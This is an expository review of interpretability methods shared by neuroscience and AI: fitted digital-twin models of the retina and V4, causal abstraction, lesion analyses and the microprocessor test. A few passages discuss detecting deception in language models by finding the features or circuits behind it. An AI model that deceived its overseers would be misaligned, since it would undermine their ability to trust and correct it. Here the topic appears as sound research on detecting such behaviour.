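The number of features found in brain recordings depends on the size of the dictionary, so it is not a finding about the brain. Wasserman and colleagues' autoencoders yielded about 9,000 interpretable patterns per brain, but a different dictionary size would have given a different number. Claims about properties that survive retraining are safer, such as the shape of a curve, the subspace a variable occupies, or the effect of removing all the features tied to one variable. Freeman and colleagues' ablation results, for example, held across 12 autoencoders whose individual features may not have matched. A study of recordings could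 go further by fitting dictionaries of several sizes to separate halves of the data, and to surrogate data with the same noise and correlations but no link to the stimulus. Features that appear equally often in the surrogate data would not be evidence of what the brain represents.

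## Dissecting a fitted model of a brain area and testing it in the animal

Features are hard to find in brain recordings because the recordings cover too few stimuli, contain noise, and miss some neurons. Researchers can get around some of these problems by training a network to reproduce the recorded responses of a brain area. Neuroscientists often call such a network a digital twin. Researchers work out how the network produces its responses, derive a prediction about the real neurons, and test that prediction in tissue or in the animal.

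A monkey may look at 2,000 images in one session, but a network can process millions. The network's responses contain no noise, researchers can inspect every unit, and gradients show how the output would change if any pixel became slightly brighter. Some questions are too big to answer by experiment alone. For instance, neurophysiologists have usually tested neurons in visual area V4 for one contrast at a time, such as shape against texture or solid against flat surfaces. They know little about how these preferences combine in a single neuron, but they can test a fitted model for all of these contrasts.

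The drawback is that the network may predict the neurons well by a different mechanism. Suppose a neuron responds equally to brightening and darkening, so that its rate is $|x|$ for a change of light $x$. Two small circuits could produce this:

$$|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x) \qquad\qquad |x| = 2\max(0,x) - x$$

In the first circuit, one pathway excites the neuron when the light brightens, and a second pathway excites it when the light darkens. In the second circuit, the brightening pathway is twice as strong, and the second pathway subtracts the change in light. The two circuits respond identically to every stimulus, but silencing the second pathway reveals the difference. The response to a brightening of 1 then stays at 1 in the first circuit and doubles to 2 in the second.

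### A retina in three layers

The retina is a good place to start because its circuit is short and well studied. Photoreceptors signal to bipolar cells, which excite the ganglion cells whose fibres run to the brain. Amacrine cells modify the signals on the way. ON cells respond when light increases and OFF cells when it decreases.

Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, recorded salamander ganglion cells during 50 minutes of natural images, which changed every second and jittered as they would with small eye movements. They then trained a convolutional network to predict the cells' firing rates from the last 400 milliseconds of images. Its first layer has eight types of unit, each with its own filter in space and time, repeated across the image. A second layer has eight more types, which combine signals across space only,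 and a third layer produces the rates. Eight types per layer was the smallest number that gave close to the best accuracy.

On a minute of new images, the network's predictions were nearly as accurate as the cells' variability allowed. This limit was estimated from only five to ten repeats of the film, and more repeats would raise the estimate. Simpler models with a single filter per cell did much worse than the network.

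The units inside the network provide better evidence about mechanism. The training data came only from ganglion cells, so nothing in it required these units to resemble bipolar or amacrine cells. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the units with 43 bipolar and amacrine cells recorded in other retinas during a flickering checkerboard. For each cell, they found the most similar unit among the network's 16 types. These matches were about as close as the best matches between two recorded cells. This comparison is much stricter than linear predictivity because it doesn't allow weighted sums of units. But most of the recorded cells were OFF cells, and the network's layers did not correspond neatly to bipolar and amacrine cells.

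### From 10,368 units to three pathways

The first layer has 8 types at 36 by 36 positions, or 10,368 units. Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, developed a way to find the few that matter for a given response, using an earlier version of this network. They split the ganglion cell's rate $r$ into one contribution from each unit:

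$$r = \sum_i z_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial r}{\partial z_i}\bigg|_{\alpha s}\, d\alpha$$

Here $z_i$ is how much the stimulus $s$ changes the input to unit $i$, compared with a grey screen. The integral is the cell's average sensitivity to that unit as the stimulus fades in from grey ($\alpha = 0$) to full strength ($\alpha = 1$).

A cell with rate $\max(0,\, z_1 - z_2 - 1)$ fires at a rate of 1 when a stimulus sets $z_1$ to 4 and $z_2$ to 2. The cell reaches its threshold when the stimulus is at half strength. Below that, neither unit has any effect, and above it the cell's sensitivities to them are 1 and −1. Averaged from the grey screen to full strength, the sensitivities are therefore 0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying them by the units' values gives contributions of 2 and −1, which add up to the rate. Sensitivities measured only at the grey screen would give contributions of zero, and those measured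 only at full strength would give contributions that add up to 2.

Many laboratory stimuli allow a further simplification. A flash that covers the whole screen affects all units of one type equally, so Tanaka and colleagues could add up the contributions within each type, which reduced 10,368 numbers to eight. For a moving bar, 288 numbers remained. They then built a small model from the types with large contributions.

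The most interesting case is the omitted stimulus response. A ganglion cell responds weakly to each flash in a regular series, but fires a large burst when a flash is missing. The burst comes later when the flashes are further apart, as if the retina had stored the interval between them. One earlier theory assumed that bipolar cells oscillate at the rhythm of the flashes, but recordings suggest that they don't. Another, which used one ON and one OFF pathway, reproduced the delay in the start of the burst but not in its peak.

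In the reduced model, an OFF type produces the small responses and two ON types produce the burst. The first ON type responds early and integrates its input over a long time, so it adds up several flashes and contributes more when they follow each other quickly. The second responds late and integrates over a short time, so only the last flash affects it. The burst therefore peaks early when flashes are fast, because the early type contributes strongly, and later when they are slow, because the late type dominates.

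Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied the same method to the later networks. For the main phenomena, the mechanisms and the evidence for them are as follows:

| Response | Mechanism in the fitted model | Evidence from real retinas |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger flashes evoke earlier firing | Delayed inhibition cuts off the excitation sooner | The OFF pathway still shows the effect when drugs block the ON pathway, as the model predicts |
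| Ganglion cells fire together when a moving bar reverses | Inhibition is stronger for cells further from the reversal and ends their excitation early | Fits an earlier model based on experiments |
| Activity runs ahead of a moving bar | Inhibition shifts the peak of activity in the direction of motion | Fits earlier proposals |
| Burst after a missing flash | Three pathways with different timing | Drug experiments suggest that ON bipolar cells are necessary, but do not test the three pathways |

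The two papers differ on the three pathways for the missing flash. Tanaka and colleagues found one OFF and two ON pathways, while Maheswaranathan and colleagues found two OFF and one ON. Both versions shift the peak correctly and agree with the drug experiments, so neither result favors one over the other. To test the later version, an experimenter could silence the ON type it identifies during a series of flashes. If that version is right, the burst should shrink and the small responses should largely remain.

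The training stimuli also limit what researchers can find by dissecting a network. A network fitted to white noise instead of natural images lacked this ON type and did not respond to missing flashes. Even the networks fitted to natural images could not distinguish an object's motion from motion of the whole scene unless the training data included films of swimming fish.

### Images made for one neuron

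Fitted models also let researchers find out which images excite a neuron most without guessing in advance. Researchers start from a random image, repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise the model neuron's firing rate, and then show the result to the real neuron. *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (Walker and colleagues, 2019) did this in mouse V1. The team recorded and modelled thousands of neurons, then showed the mice images synthesised for a selection of those neurons. These images drove the neurons more strongly than control images did, and many had more complex patterns than the striped patches that textbooks describe. In the same year, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a task-trained network, with a mapping fitted to recordings, to push neurons in monkey V4 beyond the activity that natural images evoked.

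A synthesised stimulus can also suggest what a cell is for. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* describes a search for the films that most excite each type of mouse ganglion cell. For one type, the model predicted a preference for places where green light decreases and ultraviolet light increases, and recordings confirmed it. This change is typical of a shift in gaze from the ground to the sky, so these cells may signal that shift.

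The largest fitted models cover the visual cortex of the mouse. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained one network on recordings from several mice watching films, then adapted it to new mice with little further data. It predicted responses to types of stimuli that were not in its training data, such as moving dots. The fitted parameters for each neuron also helped predict its anatomical type, which had been identified independently by electron microscopy.

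Many such models have a shared core that extracts features from the image and a readout that selects features for each neuron. This makes them better at showing what neurons respond to than how neurons compute their responses. For example, the model of macaque V1 in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* takes its core from ConvNeXt, an existing image-recognition network. The readout learns where each neuron's receptive field is and uses the features found there. Researchers can use the model to search for images that excite or suppress a neuron, but if they dissected its core, they would mostly be studying ConvNeXt.

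### Shrinking a model of V4

A fitted model with millions of parameters may be as hard to understand as the brain area it models. Abbasi-Asl and Yu tried compressing such models in *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4* (2020). In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (2023 preprint; final version in *Nature*, February 2026), Cowley, Stan and colleagues compressed such models much further and tested the results in monkeys.

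They began with a large model that passed features from ResNet50, an image-recognition network, through an ensemble of smaller networks trained on 44 recording sessions from three monkeys. Each session covered about 50 neurons and 2,000 images. On held-out sessions, the ensemble explained a median of 60% of the variance not due to noise, compared with 45% for a linear map from ResNet50.

Next they trained a five-layer network that works directly on pixels, using the ensemble's predictions for 12 million images. Collecting real responses to that many images would take 6,000 sessions at 2,000 images per session. Then they removed filters that contributed little, until performance had dropped by 5% relative to the ensemble. This produced a separate compact model for each neuron, with a median of 164 filters and roughly 5,000 times fewer parameters than the ensemble's 60 million. The compact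 models still explained 55% of the variance.

Cowley and colleagues conclude that the networks commonly used to model V4 are much larger than necessary. A small network is enough for the finished model, but they needed the large one to find it. The same five-layer network explained only 11% of the variance when they trained it directly on the recordings.

For the tests in monkeys, the researchers chose or synthesised images with models trained on earlier sessions, then showed them in later ones:

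| Images shown | Average effect on the V4 neurons |
|---|---|
| Best of 500,000 natural images | About 2.4 times the response to random images |
| Images synthesised to maximise the response | About 2.5 times the response to random images |
| Natural images changed slightly to raise the response | 84% above the unchanged images |
| Natural images changed slightly to lower the response | 33% below the unchanged images |

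The slight changes averaged 4% of the pixel range, and the pictures looked almost the same to a person. There are countless ways to change an image this little, so it is impressive that the models found ones that reliably moved the neurons in the predicted direction. The models were less reliable for images far from natural ones. They predicted that the synthesised images would drive the neurons clearly more strongly than the best natural images, but the neurons responded about equally to both.

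In the compact models, the first three layers had many filters, which were similar from neuron to neuron, while the later layers had few filters, which differed much more. Cowley and colleagues then made the models of all the neurons share their first three layers. With ten filters in each shared layer, the models were more accurate than the linear map from ResNet50, and accuracy levelled off at around 50 filters per layer. V4 neurons may therefore differ mainly in how they combine a small common set of features.

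One compact model preferred small dots, although none of its filters looked like a dot. Four filters in the third layer detect the curved corners of a dot. Suppose each filter sends a signal of strength 1 to a point three pixels inwards from the curve it detects. For a dot with a radius of three pixels, all four signals meet at the centre and add up to 4. For a radius of eight, they land in four separate places, so no point receives more than 1. With a threshold of 2, only the small dot produces a response. In the actual model, two more filters detect long edges and inhibit the response to large dots, while tiny dots activate the curve filters too weakly.

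The monkey experiments confirmed that some V4 neurons prefer dots, but they did not test how the neurons detect them. If the compact model is right, these neurons should receive excitation from cells that prefer curves and inhibition from cells that prefer long edges. But V4 may use a different mechanism. The compact models have no loops, so they cannot include a mechanism that relies on feedback, and pruning favours solutions with few filters over others that the brain might use. The same preference for small models contributed to the false attractors in recurrent networks fitted to partial recordings.

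### Three features for one cortical neuron

Researchers can also simplify a model that is biologically detailed from the start. Neuroscientists at the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior did this with models of neurons in the rat's cortex. Each model divided a neuron into thousands of compartments and included several kinds of ion channel and thousands of synapses. The researchers simulated a single condition, a touch to a whisker of an anaesthetised rat.

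Instead of deciding in advance what mattered, they grouped the active synapses by distance from the cell body (in steps of 50 micrometres), by time (in steps of one millisecond), and by whether they excited or inhibited the neuron. An optimisation procedure then found the weight for each group that best predicted the neuron's spikes. The result was roughly

$$P(\text{spike}) = \phi\Big(\sum_{\text{active synapses}} w_{\text{space}}(d)\, w_{\text{time}}(t) \;-\; \text{penalty for recent spikes}\Big)$$

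where $d$ is a synapse's distance from the cell body, $t$ is the time since it was active, and excitatory and inhibitory synapses have separate weights. Three features were therefore enough: where the input arrives, when it arrives, and how recently the neuron fired. Input from more than about 500 micrometres away hardly mattered. The formula predicted spikes with 97% accuracy, and it worked for seven model neurons with very different shapes and ion channels.

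An accuracy of 97% is hard to judge without a baseline. A neuron that fires five times a second is silent in 99.5% of milliseconds, so if every millisecond counts equally, a model that never predicts a spike is right 99.5% of the time. Also, the formula predicts a simulated neuron, so it can be no more accurate about real neurons than the simulation is. Still, seven different neurons perform the same simple computation, which supports the view that much biological detail does not affect the algorithm, at least in this condition. When a rat actively moves its whiskers, predicting the spikes takes additional features.

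One of the researchers has proposed using the same strategy on language models. Interpretability researchers would choose a condition that matters for safety, such as when deception would be useful, and look for the few features that predict the model's behaviour there. I think it is sensible to start with a narrow condition, and the finding that about 200 neurons handle subject-verb agreement in Llama suggests that this can work.

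The large reduction is less likely to carry over to language models. Most of the complexity in the simulated neuron came from its physical parts, and much of it did not matter for the spikes. A unit in a language model is already as simple as the reduced formula. The model's complexity is in its weights, which training adjusted to improve its predictions. A neuron's output at any moment is also either a spike or no spike, whereas a language model's output is one of many thousands of tokens.

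A model fitted under narrow conditions can lack parts it would need under other conditions. For example, a retina network fitted to white noise lacks the cells needed to detect a missing flash, and its responses to white noise don't reveal the gap. Similarly, if deception is rare, a reduced language model could be very accurate on ordinary text but omit the part that produces deception. To avoid this, researchers would first have to find examples of deception, which may be the hardest step.

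### Building the fly's circuit into the network

In the fruit fly, researchers can reduce the uncertainty about mechanism by building knowledge of the real circuit into the network. *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* does this with a network that predicts a male fly's courtship behaviour from what he sees. A layer between the input and output has one unit for each type of LC neuron, which carry visual signals to the central brain. When the network trains on data from flies with one type silenced, the researchers switch off the matching unit.

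This procedure, called knockout training, uses the kind of evidence that separated the two circuits for $|x|$. A network trained only on normal flies could divide the computation among its units in any way that produced the right behaviour. With knockout training, removing a unit must also change the network's behaviour in the way that silencing the matching cell type changes the fly's. The trained network predicted how real LC neurons respond to stimuli it had not seen in training. Silencing a single type often has only a small effect on behaviour, so the model's predictions about combinations of types may be more useful, and experimenters can test them.

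Another approach uses the wiring diagram, or connectome. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network from the measured connections between 64 cell types in the fly's motion pathways. The connectome does not specify how strong each synapse is or how fast each neuron responds, so they set these values by training the network to detect motion. This makes it a task-trained network, not a fitted model. Its agreement with recordings from 26 earlier studies is informative because training did not use those recordings. The wiring removes most of the freedom that lets ordinary networks learn rotated or mixed solutions, since every unit stands for an identified cell type with known partners.

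Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, relied on the wiring even more directly. He used the pattern of connections in the fly's optic lobe to predict that three types of Dm3 cell and three types of TmY cell help detect form and respond to the local orientation of a stimulus. Experimenters can check this by recording from these cells.

A wiring diagram shows which neurons could affect each other, but not how strongly. Recordings alone can't show this either, because two neurons driven by an unrecorded third will fire together even if neither affects the other. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes to measure these effects by stimulating neurons, using the connectome to decide where to look. The experimenter controls the stimulation, so an unrecorded neuron can't be the cause of both the stimulation and the response.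 In a linear model based on the connectome, the fly brain's activity is best described by many small and largely independent circuits. If this holds in real flies, experimenters could measure these circuits a few neurons at a time.

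## Testing the methods by intervention and on systems already understood

Stimulating a neuron can show that it affects another neuron, but not what that effect contributes to an algorithm. Researchers who study artificial networks can intervene much more freely, and they have developed a test of whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Both they and neuroscientists can also check whether their methods give the right answer on systems they already understand.

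### Swapping a partial sum

The main interventions in artificial networks have counterparts in neuroscience. Ablation switches off part of a network or fixes its activity, much as a lesion or a drug removes the contribution of some brain tissue. Activation patching runs a network on two inputs and copies part of the activity from one run into the other. The nearest equivalent in an animal is targeted stimulation, which imposes a chosen pattern of activity on specific neurons.

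*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used patching to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher writes down a candidate algorithm with its intermediate variables and guesses where the network represents each one. If the guesses are right, replacing the activity at one of these locations with activity from another run should change the network's output exactly as changing the corresponding variable changes the algorithm's output.

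Their example is a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Suppose it adds $x$ and $y$ first and holds the result at a location L. The output for the input (1, 2, 3) is 6. If we then run the network on (4, 5, 6) and copy the activity at L into the run on (1, 2, 3), L should hold 9 instead of 3, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Every digit in (4, 5, 6) is 3 higher than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so copying the sum of any two digits raises the total by 6. An input such as (4, 7, 9) separates the possibilities:

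| What L holds | Output after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Output after copying from (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 12 | 14 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 17 |
| $x + z$ | 12 | 15 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 20 |
| Something the output doesn't depend on | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs, which means a million swaps for three digits. The last row shows the advantage of patching over a linear probe. A probe might decode $x + y$ perfectly from a location that has no influence on the output, but a swap there would leave the output unchanged.

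They applied the test to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". The candidate algorithm compares matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the results step by step. After training, BERT, an early transformer language model, judged 88% of new sentence pairs correctly, and the swaps showed that it partly followed this algorithm. An older type of recurrent network learned the training examples almost perfectly but judged only 46% of new pairs correctly, and the swaps showed no sign that it followed the algorithm.

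*Causal Abstraction* (2023) later treated patching and several related techniques as special cases of this test, and extended the test to variables spread across many units.

A full swap in a brain would require recording every neuron that holds the variable, then reproducing their activity on another trial without disturbing anything else. The hypothalamic stimulation described earlier activated five neurons at a time. Kim and colleagues came closer by imposing a new heading on the fruit fly's compass. A complete test would also check that the fly then steers by that heading.

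### Activity that never occurs naturally

An intervention can mislead if it pushes activity outside its normal range. Suppose a neuron has the rate

$$r = \max(0,\; s + a - 10)$$

where $s$ is a signal between 0 and 5, and $a$ comes from a unit that always fires at 10. That unit carries no information. Yet setting it to zero silences the neuron for every value of $s$, which makes the unit look essential for transmitting the signal. Fixing the unit at its average of 10 instead changes nothing.

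A brain region that supplies steady excitation could lead to the same mistake. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a region involved in song disrupted singing immediately, while permanent lesions disrupted it only temporarily. They attribute the immediate disruption to disturbed activity in downstream circuits, so the disruption doesn't show what the silenced region computes.

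Copying activity from a real run is safer than setting it to zero, but the combination of values can still be abnormal. Suppose two units, $a$ and $b$, always have the same activity in normal runs, so a third unit that computes $\max(0, a - b)$ stays at zero. If a researcher copies $a = 7$ into a run where both were 2, the third unit outputs 5 and may change the network's behavior through a pathway that is never normally active. Using light to make a group of neurons fire at the same instant can also create unnatural combinations of activity in a brain.

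The opposite mistake is to underestimate a part because others compensate for its loss. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that when researchers ablate attention heads in a language model, later components partly make up for them, by an amount that varies with the input. If a head supplies 3 of the 5 units of evidence for a word, and a later head adds 2 whenever that evidence is missing, the total falls only from 5 to 4, so the ablated head seems to contribute 1 unit instead of 3. Since the model's weights are fixed, this compensation requires no learning.

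Combining several interventions can expose such arrangements. In mice that have to remember a movement before making it, an area at the front of the motor cortex stays active in both hemispheres during the delay. In an experiment described by Hu and colleagues, Li and colleagues briefly silenced this area on one side, and its activity soon returned to the pattern that predicted the movement. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. The intact side had evidently restored the other, so each hemisphere can maintain the plan, and the connection between them corrects errors. Silencing only one side would have left it unclear where the restored activity came from.

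### Several algorithms for one network

An explanation can pass every swap and still not be unique. For example, a network could keep $x$, $y$ and $z$ in three separate units and add them in a single step at the output. If we treat the units for $x$ and $y$ as one location, copying both changes the output exactly as copying $x + y$ would. The same is true of the units for $y$ and $z$ with $y + z$, and of those for $x$ and $z$ with $x + z$. All three two-step algorithms therefore pass all million swaps, although the network never computes a partial sum.

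Comparing the location's activity for inputs with the same sum would also help here. If the location held only $x + y$, its activity would be the same for 4 + 5 as for 2 + 7, but it differs.

The problem becomes much worse if researchers may translate between network and algorithm in any way they like. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can then be matched to any algorithm. For example, the translation could be a huge lookup table that does the algorithm's computation itself. The table could assign every network state the intermediate values the algorithm requires, then turn a swapped set of values back into a state that produces the right output.

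Most interpretability studies avoid this by allowing only linear translations, on the assumption that networks represent features as directions. If that assumption is wrong, a linear test could reject an algorithm that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for accuracy. Neuroscientists must similarly decide how flexible a map from network to brain may be.

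Some evidence suggests that explanations are more stable when they describe the algorithm rather than its parts. Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models in which the algorithm behind a circuit stayed relatively consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. This makes it more plausible that the circuits are real regularities, but a rival description might still fit all of those models equally well.

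### Seven analyses of a video-game chip

Researchers can also test a method by applying it to something engineers fully understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did this with a simulation of every wire and all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They treated the start-up of each of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as a behaviour, and each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike.

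A good explanation of the chip would be that it repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. None of the analyses came close to this:

| Analysis | Result | What it got wrong or missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types, some with recognisable jobs | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
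| Removing one transistor at a time | Some removals stopped only one game | Those transistors perform general operations, such as parts of an addition |
| Tuning to the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong tuning in a few transistors | None of the five examples shown is directly involved in setting that brightness |
| Correlations between transistors | Weak for most pairs, but strong coordination across 64 transistors | Similar statistics in brains need not reveal how the parts interact |
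| Average activity of each region | Rhythms that differed between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predicting one region from another's past (Granger causality) | Correctly found that registers affect the accumulator, where results collect | Missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that followed the clock and the switch between reading and writing | Little about how the chip processes instructions |

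In the lesion experiments, removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining few hundred affected only some of the games. Researchers who interpreted these results as they would lesions in an animal might conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

These methods may work better on brains than they did on the chip. The games are stored programs that all run on the same transistors, so we would not expect to find a game in any particular transistor. A brain stores much of what it has learned in its connections, which makes it more likely that some neurons specialise. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one addition, instead of starting a whole game. Their conclusion that more data alone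 would not help is harder to dispute, because they already had complete data on the chip.

### Guessing a network's design from its scores

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested prediction scores more directly in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. They replaced the brain with an artificial network and checked whether the usual scores could identify its architecture from six candidates, including ordinary convolutional networks, a recurrent network called CORnet-S and a vision transformer. For most targets, the correct candidate had the same architecture but different starting weights. The conditions were better than in any real experiment, with no noise, 3,000 recorded units per layer and the correct architecture always among the candidates.

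The correct architecture scored highest on linear predictivity for most layers, but a wrong candidate scored higher for several layers of three networks. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the recurrent network CORnet-S scored highest. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain area might have concluded that the area relied on feedback. On centred kernel alignment (CKA), the correct architecture scored highest for every target tested, although some wrong candidates came close.

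To compare sets of images, Han and colleagues used the index

$$\frac{\text{score of correct design} - \text{mean score of the others}}{\text{score of correct design} + \text{mean score of the others}}$$

With scores of 0.8 and 0.6 this is 0.14, and with equal scores it is zero. Realistic images gave higher values than images of texture and noise, even in early layers. This matters because Brain-Score used texture and noise images to compare models of V1 and V2. But there were only 135 of those images, compared with about 3,000 in each of the other sets, which may account for part of the difference.

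In practice no candidate model will match a brain in every detail, and researchers usually want to know about a general feature, such as whether the brain uses something like attention. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 vision transformers as models of three targets, excluding the exact target design from the candidates. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily. The difference between the groups was not significant in 15 of the targets' layers when measured by CKA, and in ten when measured by linear predictivity.

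AlexNet predicted monkey recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, or slightly better. So even if the monkey's visual cortex were an AlexNet, we would not expect AlexNet to score higher than it already does. Linear predictivity may therefore be of little further use for identifying architecture. Han and colleagues recommend testing anatomy separately and designing stimuli for which the candidate models predict different responses. For example, early interactions between distant parts of an image could occur in a densely connected network but should not occur in one with only local connections.

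### Trying out methods on trained networks

A chip has a known design but little in common with a brain. Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that trained networks are a better testing ground because they consist of similar units and learn their tasks. Lindsay also counts it as an advantage that nobody knows the networks' algorithms beforehand, since researchers who know the right answer may steer a method towards it. Lindsay and Bau make the same argument in a later article, *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*.

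When the correct answer isn't known, researchers have to judge a method by whether its results lead to correct predictions. Lindsay proposes four grades, from lowest to highest: no interpretable result, an interpretable result that suggests no experiment, a result that suggests an experiment, and a result that the experiment confirms. Suppose a network classifies noisy pictures of digits, and an analysis finds separate patterns of activity for the digit and for the noise. Removing the noise patterns should then improve classification. If it does, the method gets the highest grade for that network. Lindsay recommends choosing the methods and networks in advance and publishing the failures.

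Single-neuron tuning has already done poorly in such a test. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* reports that Lindsay's team found units in an image network that fired only for certain objects, like the hypothetical "grandmother neuron" that responds only to one's grandmother. These units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to recognise things.

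Lesioning worked better in a study by Katharina Dobs and her colleagues, which The Transmitter also describes. They trained one network to recognise 450 kinds of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities. Disabling some units impaired recognition of either faces or objects but not both, while damaging an early layer impaired both equally. As a control, they trained a network on food, expecting no specialisation because no one had found a food area in the visual cortex. The network developed separate units for food anyway, and other teams later found areas of the human brain that respond to it. It is rare for a result in a network to precede the corresponding discovery in people.

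### From localisers to levels of analysis

Dobs's experiment resembles a functional localiser, a standard procedure in human brain imaging. The procedure finds the areas involved in some ability by comparing responses to two sets of stimuli. For language, people might read sentences and lists of made-up words, and the language areas are those that respond more strongly to the sentences.

The procedure carries over to language models with few changes. A researcher can rank a model's units by how much more strongly they respond to sentences than to lists of made-up words, ablate the top 1%, and test the model's grammar. Ablating the same number of random units provides a baseline. This baseline is fairly weak because the selected units may simply be more active than most, and removing such units could damage almost any ability. A stricter comparison would ablate units that are equally active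 but don't distinguish sentences from lists of made-up words. The researcher should also test an ability that ought to survive, such as arithmetic with digits, because a loss of grammar could otherwise just mean that the model had stopped working.

A localiser identifies which units to study, but doesn't show what they compute. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) includes localisation in a wider plan to organise interpretability research by Marr's three levels. For subject-verb agreement, a claim at the computational level might be that a model can complete sentences grammatically. A claim at the algorithmic level might be that the model finds the subject, determines whether it is singular or plural, then chooses the verb. A claim at the implementation level might be that particular neurons encode the subject's number. The circuit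 of about 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found in Llama belongs mainly to the implementation level.

He and colleagues argue that interpretability research has concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational level. In their main example, deception, researchers would have to define what counts as deception by a model and establish when it occurs before looking for a deception circuit. Only then can they ask how the model represents both the truth and its intention to deceive, and which components do so. I think this requirement is the most useful thing the framework offers. If one set of test prompts mixes deliberate deception with ordinary mistakes, even a flawless ablation study will find components for the mixture rather than for deception.

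### What each result entitles us to conclude

Hu and colleagues explain how strong a claim each kind of evidence can support. For the reward-prediction feature in Llama, the evidence so far shows that the model contains information about the prediction error and that the model's choices depend on the feature. It does not show what the feature does.

If the feature carries the error that updates Llama's values, raising the feature's activation after a choice should make Llama more likely to repeat that choice in the same situation, with little effect on unrelated choices. There would be no reason to expect such a selective effect from a general surprise signal. Researchers would still need to find which components compute the error and which use it, and then check whether other models organise the process the same way.

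Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a model as only a hypothesis about the outside world, so researchers who want to explain a brain must also test it with independent evidence. The dot-detecting circuit in the compact V4 models still needs this test.

The methods therefore differ in how well they transfer to brains:

| Method | What it requires | Does a brain supply it? | Strongest result so far |
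|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning and decoding | Activity recorded alongside a known variable | Yes | Dopamine neurons fire less when an expected reward fails to arrive |
| Linear predictivity and CKA | Responses of both systems to the same stimuli | Yes, with noise and few neurons | CKA identified every target network tested by Han and colleagues, under ideal conditions |
| Fixed-point analysis | All the weights, or an accurate model of the dynamics | Rarely | Explained how a trained network stores and switches between eight memories |
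| Sparse autoencoders | Very many samples with little noise | Partly | Found the features with which Claude counts characters |
| Dissecting a fitted model | Many recorded responses, then new experiments | Yes, especially in the visual system | Barely visible changes to images raised or lowered the firing of V4 neurons as predicted |
| Ablation and lesions | Removing chosen parts without disturbing the rest | Partly, because other circuits react | Silencing one or both hemispheres showed how mice maintain a planned movement |
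| Patching and targeted stimulation | Imposing chosen activity on chosen units | Only for small groups of neurons or simple variables | The fly's compass kept an artificial heading |
| Causal abstraction | A proposed algorithm, and full control of the variables to swap | Not yet | BERT partly follows a step-by-step algorithm for comparing sentences, as Geiger and colleagues showed |
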